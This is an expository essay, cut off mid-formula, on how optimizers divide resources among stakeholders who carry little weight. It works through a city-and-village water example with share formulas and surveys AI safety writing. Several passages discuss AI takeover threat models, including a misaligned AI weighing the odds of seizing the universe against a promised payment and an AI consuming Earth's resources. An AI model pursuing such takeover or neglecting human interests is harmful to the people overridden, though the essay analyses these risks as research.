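# How powerful optimizers treat stakeholders who carry little weight in their objectives

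## Small interests, nominal representation and neglect

An optimizer is a system that searches for the option that scores highest on some objective. A program that plans delivery routes is an optimizer, and so, loosely, is a firm that picks the most profitable of several plans. The choice usually affects many people, but the objective rarely gives them equal weight, and some get very little. Economists, engineers and AI safety researchers have all asked what happens to those people, and whether they fare better or worse as the optimizer becomes more capable.

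Two conjectures about how a powerful agent treats a small interest both sound obvious, but they can't both be right about the same case. One is that the agent might satisfy the interest in passing if it cares about it even slightly, because doing so takes few resources. The other is that the agent might sacrifice the interest whenever that helps with anything else, because larger interests easily outweigh it.

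Writers on AI give reasons both for satisfying small interests and for overriding them. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* treats humans as the powerful party. It argues that AI systems may develop preferences nobody intended, some of which take little to satisfy, and that refusing these needlessly makes an adversary of a system that might have cooperated. Developers should therefore consider granting them, as long as the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously and granting them neither makes it less useful nor risks giving it more ambitious aims. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that a powerful AI would have a reason to override the interests of the living world, because plants and animals contain energy that it could consume to carry out its other plans better or faster.

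The argument that an interest takes few resources to satisfy leaves out what else those resources could achieve, and the argument that trampling it brings some gain leaves out how much the trampling itself would lower the agent's score. Comparing these two quantities requires knowing what the objective contains and in what amounts.

### Optimizers and objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the narrowest definition in common use. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective function. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.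 Planning algorithms are optimizers, and so are the learning algorithms that adjust a neural network's parameters. The trained networks may or may not be.

Other writers define optimization more broadly. Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, asks what a computer program solving a problem and a team of people building a house have in common, and proposes a notion of "optimizing system" that includes both the optimizer and what it works on. According to *Defining optimization*, the field has no accepted formal definition, and people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it. The Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization* explains that modern microeconomics starts from the assumption that individuals and corporations each optimize their own measure of economic satisfaction. The broad sense is the useful one for studying small interests,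 because a firm can neglect people as thoroughly as a program can, even though no single document or person holds the firm's objective function.

It is less clear how well the word "optimizer" fits current AI models. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) argues that we should not expect AIs to act as optimizers without considerable effort to make them do so, because only a tiny fraction of the ways a system could behave over time amount to optimizing one fixed quantity. It also reports that models' errors become less coherent over longer sequences of actions, and sometimes as models get larger. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) points to evidence on the other side, namely that larger models have more internally consistent preferences and that developers increasingly train for coherence directly. These findings are compatible, since a model can have consistent preferences and still pursue them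 erratically through a long task. Results about optimizers apply to such a model only roughly, and apply better where its behaviour is steadier.

The objective is the function the optimizer actually maximizes, which may differ from what its designers or the public want. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores in those mazes, so success in training doesn't reveal which goal the agent has learned. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may head for the red objects. Similarly, designers can include a person's interest in the objective they train on, and the trained system may still pursue an objective that lacks it.

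### The city and the village

A planner has 1,000 units of water to divide between a city and a village. The village needs 5 units to survive. The planner chooses the division that makes the following sum as large as possible:

0.999 × (benefit to the city) + 0.001 × (benefit to the village)

The city and the village are the planner's stakeholders, meaning the parties whose interests its choices affect. The numbers 0.999 and 0.001 are their weights, and the planner's objective is a weighted sum, also called a linear scalarization. The example does not specify how each side's benefit grows with the water it receives, which matters a good deal. Benefit might rise steadily with every unit, or the interest might be satiable, meaning that a limited quantity satisfies it almost completely and more adds very little, as one would expect of drinking water in a village.

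A group's weight tells a reader little about its influence unless the reader also knows the unit in which the group's benefit is measured. Suppose the planner has been recording the village's benefit in thousands of litres of usable water and switches to litres. Every figure for the village becomes 1,000 times as large. If the village's weight stays at 0.001, its influence also grows a thousandfold, as if the planner had kept the old unit and raised the weight to 1.

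The village has nominal representation because its interest appears in the stated objective, even if that interest never changes a decision. Neglect is an outcome in which an interest receives nothing, or less than it needs to survive, though respecting it would take little from others. If the village ends up with fewer than 5 units, the planner has neglected it, because providing the missing water would have taken at most half a percent of the supply from the city.

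Economic efficiency does not protect stakeholders who carry little weight. Economists call an outcome efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if nobody can improve it for one party without making it worse for another. If the city has some use for every unit of water, giving it all 1,000 is Pareto-optimal, because any water for the village would have to come from the city.

A low weight is not a fault in itself. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) concerns AI agents that deal with other people on a user's behalf. Such an agent should guard its user's private information and hold the user's position under pressure, even though the other person has interests too. Few people would want it to weigh both sides equally. A complaint about neglect is narrower than one about inequality, because it applies only when a party lost something vital that another could have given up almost without noticing.

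### Stakeholders and salience

R. Edward Freeman introduced the word "stakeholder" to management theory in 1984. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) give two definitions from his work. The wide one covers everyone who can affect an organization's purpose or is affected by its pursuit. The narrow one covers only those without whose support the organization would not exist. The narrow definition excludes the village if the planner can do without it, so the wide one fits better here, particularly its inclusion of people who are affected. It covers a great many people, and Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is now a stakeholder in public-facing AI. They study people with no direct contract with the systems they influence, such as Reddit's volunteer moderators, who made more than 8,000 forums private to protest the company's data dealings with AI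 firms.

With so many claimants, managers have to choose whom to attend to. Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed an account of how they choose in a 1997 paper on stakeholder identification. They defined salience as the degree to which managers give priority to competing claims, and they tied it to three attributes that a manager may perceive in a claimant:

- Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants from others.
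- Legitimacy is the rightfulness of the claim by a society's norms, often with some legal standing behind it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), which applies the scheme to AI supply chains, stresses how far this can come apart from power: criminals may have plenty of influence and no legitimate claim.
- Urgency combines how time-sensitive a claim is with how critical it is to the claimant.

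The more of these attributes a manager thinks a claimant has, the more salient the claimant is. The 1997 paper describes claimants with only urgency as "mosquitoes buzzing in the ears", a phrase that *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) repeats. The later paper's example is a researcher with a tight deadline who is studying software that predicts reoffending. Mitchell, Agle and Wood called claimants with legitimacy and urgency but no power "dependent", because they need somebody else's power to get anything done. Their example was the residents and wildlife of Prince William Sound after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and the village belongs in the same class.

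The theory describes what managers do, but later authors have adapted it to prescribe what they ought to do. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) adds harm as a fourth criterion, so that people whom a project could badly hurt count even if they are weak. A 2022 proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI*, goes further and has project teams identify which groups are least powerful and whose influence is limited. This exercise could place a powerless group near the top of the list, whereas a manager of the kind described in 1997 would have overlooked it.

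Here "low salience" is a descriptive term that applies to optimizers in general, not only to managers. A stakeholder has low salience if it has little influence on the optimizer's choice, whatever the merit of its claim. The cause may be a small weight, poor measurement, a lack of power, or a lack of attention, as when an interest is too minor to be worth examining.

### Four situations that look alike from outside

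If the village's wells run dry, an observer who sees only that result can't tell why, because at least four different objectives could have produced it.

The village may be absent from the objective altogether. The planner then maximizes the city's benefit, and the village's loss is an externality, a harm to someone who has no part in the decision and whom the decider need not compensate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that places an order for its user. The order affects the vendor's order book, a rival's revenue and the manufacturer's cash, and perhaps the risk to workers if the product matters for their safety. None of these parties took part in the delegation that authorized the order. The usual remedies are liability and regulation. Liability works only if someone can trace the harm to an actor, which is harder when an agent has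 placed many orders before anyone reviews them.

The village may instead have a small weight in the objective, as in the sum above. A large enough gain to the village would then justify a small enough loss to the city, but whether such a trade ever comes up is an open question.

The objective may instead include the interest, even with a generous weight, but measure it badly. If the planner counts water released toward the village and the canal leaks, the village's score is high while its people go thirsty, and raising its weight sends more water into the ground. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies agents that maximize a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people value. In the paper's formal model, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind causes catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying the proxy, whereas an agent with suitably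 limited capabilities can improve on the present situation.

Finally, a planner may rank the village's interest strictly below the city's. It first finds the divisions that are best for the city, then uses the village's interest only to break ties. If the city can always use one more unit, there are no ties, and the village gets nothing. No gain to the village, however large, can change this, because a strict ranking doesn't allow trade-offs between the two interests. Rankings are common in AI systems. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, for example, describes a "Chain of Command" in which each policy and instruction has a level of authority that settles conflicts. Ranking alone doesn't produce neglect there, because a user's instruction still governs wherever nothing above it conflicts, but it can when the higher consideration affects every choice.

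Only the absent village lacks nominal representation. In the other three cases, the objective's defenders could point to where it mentions the interest, but they would still need to find out whether the mention affects any decisions. Stated goals often can't settle a decision on their own. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave, describes its overarching goals as "too broad to dictate specific actions" in complex cases where they might conflict. People can also be included without affecting decisions. Ajmani and colleagues discuss "participation washing", in which a project consults the affected public superficially, sometimes with researchers trying to correct participants' opinions instead of engaging with them.

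Each case also needs a different fix. An interest missing from the objective has to be added as a term, and one that is measured badly needs a better measure. Raising an interest's weight may help if the weight is small, but it has no effect if the interest ranks strictly below another.

### Small weight and small scale

An interest can be "small" in two senses, which are easy to confuse. It has little weight if it counts for little in the agent's objective, and it is small in scale if satisfying it would take a tiny fraction of the agent's resources. The village may count for little in the objective even if satisfying its interests would take a lot of resources.

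A stakeholder's weight and the scale of its need vary independently. If the planner has 1,000,000 units instead of 1,000, the village's need falls from 0.5 percent of the supply to 0.0005 percent, while its weight stays at 0.001. If the village grows until it needs 900 of the original 1,000 units, the scale of its need is very large but its weight is still small. A hospital inside the city might need only 5 units and carry enormous weight.

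The hopeful conjecture is mostly about how few resources small stakeholders need, and the gloomy one is mostly about how little they count in the objective, which is partly why people who hold them talk past each other. Sparing the village might take only a millionth of the planner's budget, but whether the planner spares it depends on how much the village's survival adds to the score compared with what the same water would add elsewhere.

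### What "more capable" can mean

The claim that a more capable optimizer would treat the village better, or worse, is ambiguous until one says what it has more of.

It may have more resources, such as a larger reservoir with the same two claimants and the same canals.

A more capable planner may have more options. With the same 1,000 units of water, it might learn to pipe water uphill, sell it to a neighbouring region, or drain the aquifer under the village's wells. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) argues generally that an agent's best plan is only the best among those it can reach, and that tool failures and memory limits, among other things, determine which plans are reachable. Removing such a limit can change the chosen plan even when the objective and the water supply stay the same. Some of the new plans may be better for the village and some much worse.

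Or the planner may have better information, such as more accurate rainfall forecasts or a gauge at the village end of the leaking canal. The gauge helps the village only if the planner's objective counts the water that arrives there, because a planner whose objective counts water released will use the information only to get better at releasing it.

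## How much of a budget a small weight commands

The amount of water a village gets depends as much on how quickly each side's benefit levels off as on the village's weight. With a weight of 0.001, a village could get nothing, 1 unit, 31 units, or close to half of a 1,000-unit reservoir. The 1-unit share, which is proportional to the weight, results from one particular relation between water and benefit.

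Economists solved this kind of problem long ago for shoppers, who divide a fixed income among goods with different prices. The planner likewise divides a fixed supply among interests that take different amounts of it to serve. The derivations below apply this standard theory of consumer demand to the planner. The figures for the city and the village are worked examples and don't come from a published study.

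### The share formula

The planner has a budget B. Interest i has weight w_i and receives x_i units, each of which uses p_i units of the budget. For example, if half the water sent to the village leaks away, the village's p is 2.

The weighted sum also requires a curve that relates units received to benefit. Economists often use a family of curves with one adjustable number, s, where an interest that already has x units gains x^(−1/s) from one more. The lower s is, the faster benefits level off. When s is 1, doubling the village's supply halves the value of its next unit, and its total benefit grows as the logarithm of its supply. Doubling the supply cuts the value of the next unit to a quarter when s is 0.5, but only to 71 percent when s is 2. As s grows without limit, the benefit becomes linear, so the thousandth unit is worth as much as the first.

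The number s is the elasticity of substitution. If serving the village becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to serving the city, the planner cuts the village's supply by about s percent relative to the city's. Economists say these curves have constant elasticity of substitution because s is the same however much water there is.

At the best division, the last unit of budget must add equally to the score wherever it goes. Otherwise the planner could do better by moving some budget from one interest to another. A unit of budget buys 1/p_i units for interest i, and each of these adds w_i × x_i^(−1/s) to the score. So for every interest

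w_i × x_i^(−1/s) / p_i = λ

where λ is a single number, the amount that one more unit of budget would add to the score. Solving for the quantity gives

x_i = (w_i / (λ × p_i))^s

and multiplying by the price gives the planner's spending on interest i:

p_i × x_i = w_i^s × p_i^(1−s) / λ^s

The last factor, λ^s, is the same for every interest, so it cancels when one divides by total spending:

share of interest i = w_i^s × p_i^(1−s) / (the sum of the same term over all interests)

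*Large-Scale Contextual Market Equilibrium Computation through Deep Learning* (2024) follows the same steps for buyers in a market. It handles linear benefits separately, because a buyer with linear benefits spends the whole budget on whichever good offers the most value for its cost. Network engineers use the planner's objective too. *Lower Bounds for the Fair Resource Allocation Problem* (2018) uses it, under the name weighted α-fairness, to divide the capacity of communication links among connection requests, where α is 1/s.

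### The city and the village at equal cost

If a unit costs the same to deliver to either side, the prices cancel and the village's share is 0.001^s / (0.999^s + 0.001^s). The village needs 5 units to survive.

| Shape of both benefits | City's units for each unit the village gets | Village's units out of 1,000 | Budget at which the village gets 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | no limit | 0 | never |
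| s = 2 | 998,001 | 0.001 | about 5 million |
| s = 1 (logarithmic) | 999 | 1 | 5,000 |
| s = 0.5 | 31.6 | 31 | 163 |
| s close to 0 | 1 | 500 | 10 |

These numbers result if the planner hands out the water a drop at a time, always to the side where the next drop adds more to the score. The city's benefit counts 999 times as much as the village's, so the city keeps receiving water until its next drop would do only 1/999 as much good as the village's. With logarithmic benefits, the good done by the next drop is inversely proportional to the amount of water a side already has, so the city ends up with 999 times as much water as the village. With s = 0.5, it is inversely proportional to the square of that amount, and the city ends up with only about 32 times as much. With s = 2, it is inversely proportional to the square root, and the city ends up with nearly a million times as much.

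With linear benefits, each extra drop is worth as much to the city as the last, so the village never gets any water. Economists call this a corner solution, because the best choice lies at the edge of what is possible. Macmillan's *Figure 4.20 A Corner Solution* gives the textbook example of a man named Greg who, at his income and the going prices, buys two Bluetooth speakers and no mystery novels. Greg may well like novels, just as the planner gives some weight to the village. With linear benefits and equal costs, a weight of 0.499 gets the village no more water than a weight of 0.001.

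In this example the village survives on 1,000 units only if s is below about 0.77. A designer who can choose the curve can therefore protect a small interest without raising its weight. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes α-fairness as a continuum. When α is 0, the objective is the sum of everyone's utility. As α grows without limit, the objective approaches a maximin rule, which maximizes the utility of the worst-off party. The bottom row of the table is close to the maximin end, where the weights hardly matter. The paper notes that engineers often use the logarithmic case to allocate bandwidth and to time traffic signals.

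If benefits are logarithmic, the village's influence also doesn't depend on the units used to measure supply. Switching from thousands of litres to litres adds the same amount to the village's score at every supply level, so the best division stays the same.

### What a larger budget does

The share formula doesn't include the budget, so if both sides have curves with the same s, a planner with ten times the water gives each side ten times as much. *New Demand Economics* (2025) derives the same result for households, whose spending shares stay the same as income rises unless some goods have a subsistence requirement. With logarithmic benefits, a budget of 10,000 units gives the village 10. That is still a thousandth of the budget, but the village survives because it needs only a fixed amount.

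The hopeful conjecture holds in that case because a richer planner incidentally satisfies the small interest. It can fail, or hold far more strongly, when the two sides' curves have different shapes.

| City's benefit | Village's benefit | Village's units from 1,000 | From 10,000 | From 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Linear | Logarithmic | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
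| Linear | Saturating | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturating | Saturating | 155 | 4,655 | 499,655 |
| Linear up to 900 units, then flat | Logarithmic | 100 | 9,100 | 999,100 |
| Logarithmic | Linear | 1 | 9,001 | 999,001 |

When the city's benefit is linear and the village's is logarithmic, the village receives only 0.001 units of water, because beyond that point more water adds more to the objective if it goes to the city. The city gains as much from its millionth unit as from its first, so it gets all the remaining water, however large the budget. The village's exact amount depends on how the city's benefit is scored. If the city earned one point per thousand units instead of one per unit, the village would get 1 unit, again at every budget. On the original scale, the village would need five-sixths of the total weight to get its 5 units.

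The "saturating" rows use a curve on which x units deliver a total benefit of 1 − e^(−0.01x), so 100 units deliver 63 percent of the maximum benefit and 500 units deliver 99 percent. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends a curve of this form as a model of how AI systems should value money. If both sides have such curves, the city gets all of the first 691 units, after which another unit is worth only 1/999 as much to the city as a first unit is to the village. The two sides split any further water equally, so the village's share approaches one half as the supply grows, although its weight is still 0.001.

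If only the village's benefit saturates, the village gets nothing, even though it is easy to satisfy, because its first unit adds about 0.00001 to the score while a unit for the city adds 0.999. The village with logarithmic benefit did slightly better only because a logarithm makes the first few drops almost infinitely valuable.

The last two rows show the opposite case. Once the city has 900 units, more would not benefit it, so the whole surplus goes to the village, whose benefit still counts with a weight of 0.001. A city with logarithmic benefits always gains from another unit, but after 999 units the planner values that gain less than a unit for a village with linear benefits, so the village gets the rest. On a budget of 1,000 units that village gets 1 unit, the same as a village with logarithmic benefits, and it gets more than that village only when the budget is larger.

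### Survival thresholds and indivisible goods

On the curves above, every extra unit does some good. But a village that needs 5 units may get no use from 1, in which case the single unit it gets from the logarithmic planner on a budget of 1,000 would be wasted. An objective can represent the need for a minimum in two different ways.

One way to protect the village is to count only water above the minimum and treat any shortfall as infinitely bad. In *New Demand Economics*, households buy a subsistence amount of one kind of good before they divide the rest of their income. If the planner does the same for the village, and benefits are logarithmic above the minimum, the village gets its 5 units plus a thousandth of the remaining 995, about 6 in total. The village's weight affects only what it gets beyond the first 5 units, so its survival no longer depends on that weight.

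The other way is to give survival a finite value. Suppose it is worth V points before weighting, that fewer than 5 units are worth nothing to the village, and that the city's benefit is logarithmic. The planner then gives the village either 5 units or none. Taking 5 units from a city that would otherwise have 1,000 lowers the score by 0.999 × (ln 1,000 − ln 995), or about 0.005. The village's survival raises it by 0.001 × V, so the planner spares the village if V is more than about 5. For comparison, doubling the city's water is worth 0.69 points before weighting. The threshold for V falls to about 0.5 at a budget of 10,000 units and about 0.005 at a million. For any positive V, the planner spares the village if the budget is large enough.

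If the city's benefit is linear, sending the same 5 units to the village reduces the city's contribution to the planner's score by 4.995 points at every budget, even when 5 units are a negligible fraction of the supply. V therefore has to exceed 4,995 whether the reservoir holds a thousand units or a billion.

Indivisible goods behave in the same way. Part of a pumping station, a vaccine course or a bridge is of little use, so a planner that would have bought a tenth of one for a stakeholder with little weight buys either the whole or nothing. The stakeholder gains if its claim is strong enough to justify buying the whole, and loses otherwise.

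### When the stakeholder sits on something useful

So far, sparing the village has required only the water the planner delivers to it. But the village may also rely on something the planner could use elsewhere. Suppose its wells draw on an aquifer holding 200 units that the planner has just learned to pipe to the city, and draining the aquifer would destroy the village. Sparing the village then leaves the city with 205 fewer units, the 5 delivered to the village and the 200 left in the aquifer.

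With a reservoir of 1,000 units and logarithmic benefits for the city, the planner now spares the village only if survival is worth more than about 187 points, up from 5. The new pipe has made the village less safe by making the planner more capable. A larger reservoir makes the village safer. With a million units, survival has to be worth only about 0.2 points, because a city with that much water gains little from 205 more units. If the city's benefits are linear, a larger reservoir doesn't help, and the threshold is nearly 205,000 points whatever the reservoir's size.

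*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses human treatment of chimpanzees as an example. Many people care about chimpanzees and work to protect them, yet chimpanzees are endangered because people also want land and wood. Having plenty of land elsewhere doesn't stop people from taking the chimpanzees' forest too. The supplement concludes that sparing humans would take up only a small part of a powerful AI's resources, but still some. In the village example, likewise, the optimizer's resources elsewhere help the stakeholder only if they make the resources the stakeholder occupies less valuable to the optimizer. This happens when further resources add less and less to the optimizer's larger interest.

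For the same reason, the fraction of the total that a concession would take proves little on its own. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* puts Earth's sunlight at 4.5 × 10^(−10) of the income of an AI that had enclosed the Sun. But a planner with linear benefits compares absolute amounts, and a tiny fraction of an enormous income can be a large amount.

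The share formula also applies when delivery uses up supply. Suppose the planner must spend 10 units of supply for every unit that reaches the village. With s = 0.5, spending on the village rises from 31 units to 91, but only 9 arrive. With s = 1, spending stays at 1 unit and a tenth of a unit arrives. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) obtains the same result for public services: at an elasticity of 1, the ratio of public to private spending doesn't depend on the price of the services. With s = 2, spending falls to a tenth of an already tiny amount. So when an interest comes to require more resources to respect, it draws more of the budget if s is below 1 and less if s is above 1.

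### Cheap substitutes

A planner's objective might not mention the village by name. Suppose it has a term for "rural households supplied", with a weight of 0.001 and a logarithmic benefit. Developers then build an estate beside the reservoir, where each household costs half as much to supply. The rural term still attracts a thousandth of the spending, but all of it goes to the estate, because the term counts every household equally and the planner supplies the cheapest ones. The village loses all its funding, even though the term has the same diminishing returns that would have protected the village if it had a term of its own.

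The same possibility arises with much higher stakes for digital minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that some conscious minds running on computers would be "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. One reason is that they may need little energy to stay alive. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. If an objective counts years of life and ignores whose they are, humans and digital minds are perfect substitutes, and the whole budget goes to the digital minds. For the budget to go to humans instead, the objective would have to count a human year more than 120 times as heavily as a digital mind's year.

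The result is less stark if human life and digital life enter the objective as separate interests. If the two have equal weights and human life costs 120 times as much, humans get 0.8 percent of spending when s is 2, half when s is 1, and 92 percent when s is 0.5. So cheaper digital life threatens the human share mainly when the objective treats it as a close substitute for human life.

The number of beneficiaries matters as well as how efficiently each one benefits. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software can be copied quickly, and that a population that grew until resources ran short would make claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable". *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that their paper defines super-beneficiaries as individuals who benefit unusually well from resources, but then counts large numbers as a way of becoming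 one. The objection is fair as a point about definitions, but it doesn't change how the planner divides the budget. If each new resident needs the same small amount and the city keeps adding residents, the city's total benefit grows in a straight line even though every resident is easily satisfied.

### Which shapes are realistic

A planner responds to the curve in its objective, so evidence about a stakeholder's own needs doesn't settle how much of the budget that stakeholder will get. A person can drink only so much water, but an objective that adds up litres delivered counts the ten-thousandth litre as much as the first. Conversely, a designer can take the logarithm of a quantity that nobody tires of, and each extra unit will then count for less.

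The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement argues that an agent with many goals is insatiable if even one of those goals is. People stop caring about more oxygen once they have enough, but someone who also wants to keep improving the world has insatiable preferences overall. An AI with a large and messy collection of goals would probably have at least one that could never be fully satisfied. Even a simple goal such as painting a particular car red might absorb unlimited resources, because the AI could always become a little more certain that the car was red or build more defences around it.

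By this argument, such an agent would find a use for everything, but a weakly weighted interest could still get a share. Suppose a third interest, with a linear benefit and a weight of one millionth, is added to the case where the city and the village both have logarithmic benefits. On a large enough budget, the third interest gets nearly everything, but only after the city has 999,000 units and the village has 1,000, which is 200 times what the village needs. The city and the village keep those amounts however large the budget becomes. A linear interest caps what every other interest gets, and whether the cap is above or below the survival level depends on how much the linear interest gains from one more unit. Tiny increases in certainty about the colour of a car might add very little, so a small weight on the village could be enough. If the village had no weight at all, it would get nothing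 as long as another use of the units offered even a tiny gain.

Writers who are more hopeful about sharing assume that human wants can be satisfied. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. For someone who cares only about total welfare, the split is about 99.99 percent as good as the best option. They suggest that from an ordinary human perspective, the split may be at least 90 percent as desirable as humans having everything, because the world would be so much richer.

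Whether that figure is plausible depends on the curve. If human benefit, measured as the gain over present resources, is logarithmic, a ten-thousandth of the total provides 90 percent of the possible gain only when the total is 10^40 times what humans have today. With s = 0.5, a total of 100,000 times is enough. With linear benefits, the split would give humans about a ten-thousandth of the benefit of having everything. The claim therefore holds only if resources grow astronomically or human wants level off considerably faster than a logarithm. Even then, the argument supports the split as a compromise, and a maximizer of total welfare would still prefer to take the last 0.01 percent. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that, on a simple utilitarian view, humanity should hand over everything and perish once it is no longer useful.

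Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines a hopeful argument in which spending on the smaller interest keeps its value without leveling off. In this argument, most people care mainly about themselves and slightly about doing good. Self-interested spending tends to lose its value quickly, while altruistic spending loses it slowly because there is usually another person to help. People who become millions of times richer should therefore end up devoting almost everything to altruism, however weak their preference for it. This is the last row of the second table, with self-interest as the city and altruism as the village.

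MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that most resources would go to whichever preferences level off most slowly, but doubt that these will be altruistic. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies just to own them, or want larger monuments than a rival has. They also look at current giving by billionaires, who hold around $16 trillion. At an assumed real return of 5 percent, that wealth yields $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away roughly $50 billion, or about 6 percent of that income. Among people in general, they report very little correlation between wealth and the proportion given to charity.

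The share formula predicts a flat proportion when self-interest and altruism have curves of the same shape. A flat proportion is also evidence against the idea that self-interest is already close to satiation among the very rich. But it is weak evidence about much greater wealth, because a person whose own wants level off only at a trillion dollars would look the same today as one whose wants never level off, and because people give or withhold money for many reasons besides the value of the next dollar.

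Developers may be able to influence the shape of an AI system's utility curve. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems so that extra resources matter less and less to them, which would make it cheap to pay a misaligned system to cooperate. In one example, an AI gives itself a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe and believes there is a 51 percent chance that humans will honour a promised payment. If the AI values resources linearly, humans would have to offer it most of the universe to make cooperation more attractive than takeover. If it has the saturating curve used above, with dollars in place of water, $394 is enough. Current training methods are too blunt to produce an exact curve, so the proposal aims only for a general tendency to prefer modest, likely payments to enormous, unlikely ones.

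Testing for that tendency requires stakes of the right size. Another AI in the same proposal has a curve that flattens 10,000 times more slowly. It is almost indifferent between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, as an AI with linear values would be, yet about $3.94 million would buy its cooperation in the takeover example.

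## What greater optimizing power does to omitted and outweighed interests

New options never lower the best score a planner can achieve, because it can keep its old plan, but they can lower what one stakeholder receives. Suppose the best known plan gives a city 100 points of benefit and a village 5, and an engineer then devises a plan that gives the city 101 and the village 0. A planner that weights the city's points at 0.999 and the village's at 0.001 will switch to the new plan, and would do so even if the old plan gave the village 900 points.

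How often further search finds plans like this depends on how strongly the two interests conflict and what the objective contains. The best-developed theory covers objectives that omit an interest entirely.

### When the objective omits an interest

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who gives a goal to a powerful agent. The model describes the world with L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something the designer wants more of, so true utility rises with every attribute. To represent limited resources, a cost function also rises with every attribute, and only states whose cost stays within a fixed limit are feasible. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

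The agent maximizes a proxy utility that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume very little about how it searches, except that it moves continuously through feasible states and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

They prove in Theorem 1 that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Suppose the final state left some omitted attribute above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy score, and the agent could raise the score by spending those resources on an attribute the proxy includes. The supposed final state therefore wasn't the best one. The result holds even if the omitted attribute doesn't obstruct the agent, as long as it uses resources that have another use.

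Theorem 1 doesn't settle whether the outcome is bad overall. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, gives an example in which true utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, but the proxy is happiness alone. Beauty drops to zero and total utility ends at about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, and a gain if it started with 2 of each, for a total of 4.

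Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which true utility falls without limit. It concerns the states that the agent has enough resources to reach, ignoring the floors, and in which true utility is at least some chosen level. The set of these states must be compact, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either beyond the agent's resources or worse than the chosen level. If this is true for every level, then a low enough floor under an omitted attribute guarantees that optimization ends at or below whatever level one picks. The proof uses the same swap as before. Among the states at or above the chosen level, one has the highest proxy score, but the agent can beat that score by draining the omitted attribute a little further.

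A simpler set of conditions, mainly diminishing returns, is enough for compactness. The benefit an attribute brings per unit of resources must shrink toward zero as the attribute grows, every unit of an attribute must use at least some minimum amount of resources, and both utility and resource use must be sums of separate contributions from each attribute.

Neth raises two objections to Theorem 2. First, the floors may not be low enough for the guarantee to apply, as in the example that started with 2 of each attribute. Second, compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, yet proxies can do harm in such a world too. He instead proposes the condition that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Combined with Theorem 1, this guarantees that an optimization process that settles will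 end in a worse state than it began in.

These results do not prove what happens to interests that get a small weight. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the agent losing nothing when an omitted attribute falls, and an agent that gives the attribute any weight does lose something. The results also measure harm by total utility, which can stay high even when a minor party is ruined. In another of Neth's examples, one attribute counts twice as much as the other, increasing either takes the same resources, and the proxy includes only the more important one. The agent drives the less important attribute to its floor, and total utility is as high as it can be, so the outcome would count as a success even if that attribute were the village's survival.

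### A small weight in place of an omission

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a platform that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so true utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are finite, so in the model the squares of the four attributes can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

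True utility rises at first and then falls. Suppose the platform starts with 1 each on revenue and engagement and 7 each on diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As it shifts resources evenly toward the two attributes in the proxy, it reaches 5 on all four, for the highest possible total of 20. It then continues until revenue and engagement are each at about 7.1 and the other two are at 0, for a total of about 14.1.

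A variation that isn't in the paper shows what a small weight would change. Put all four attributes in the objective, and give well-being a weight of w while the others have a weight of 1. At the best feasible state each attribute is proportional to its weight, and well-being comes to

10w / √(3 + w²)

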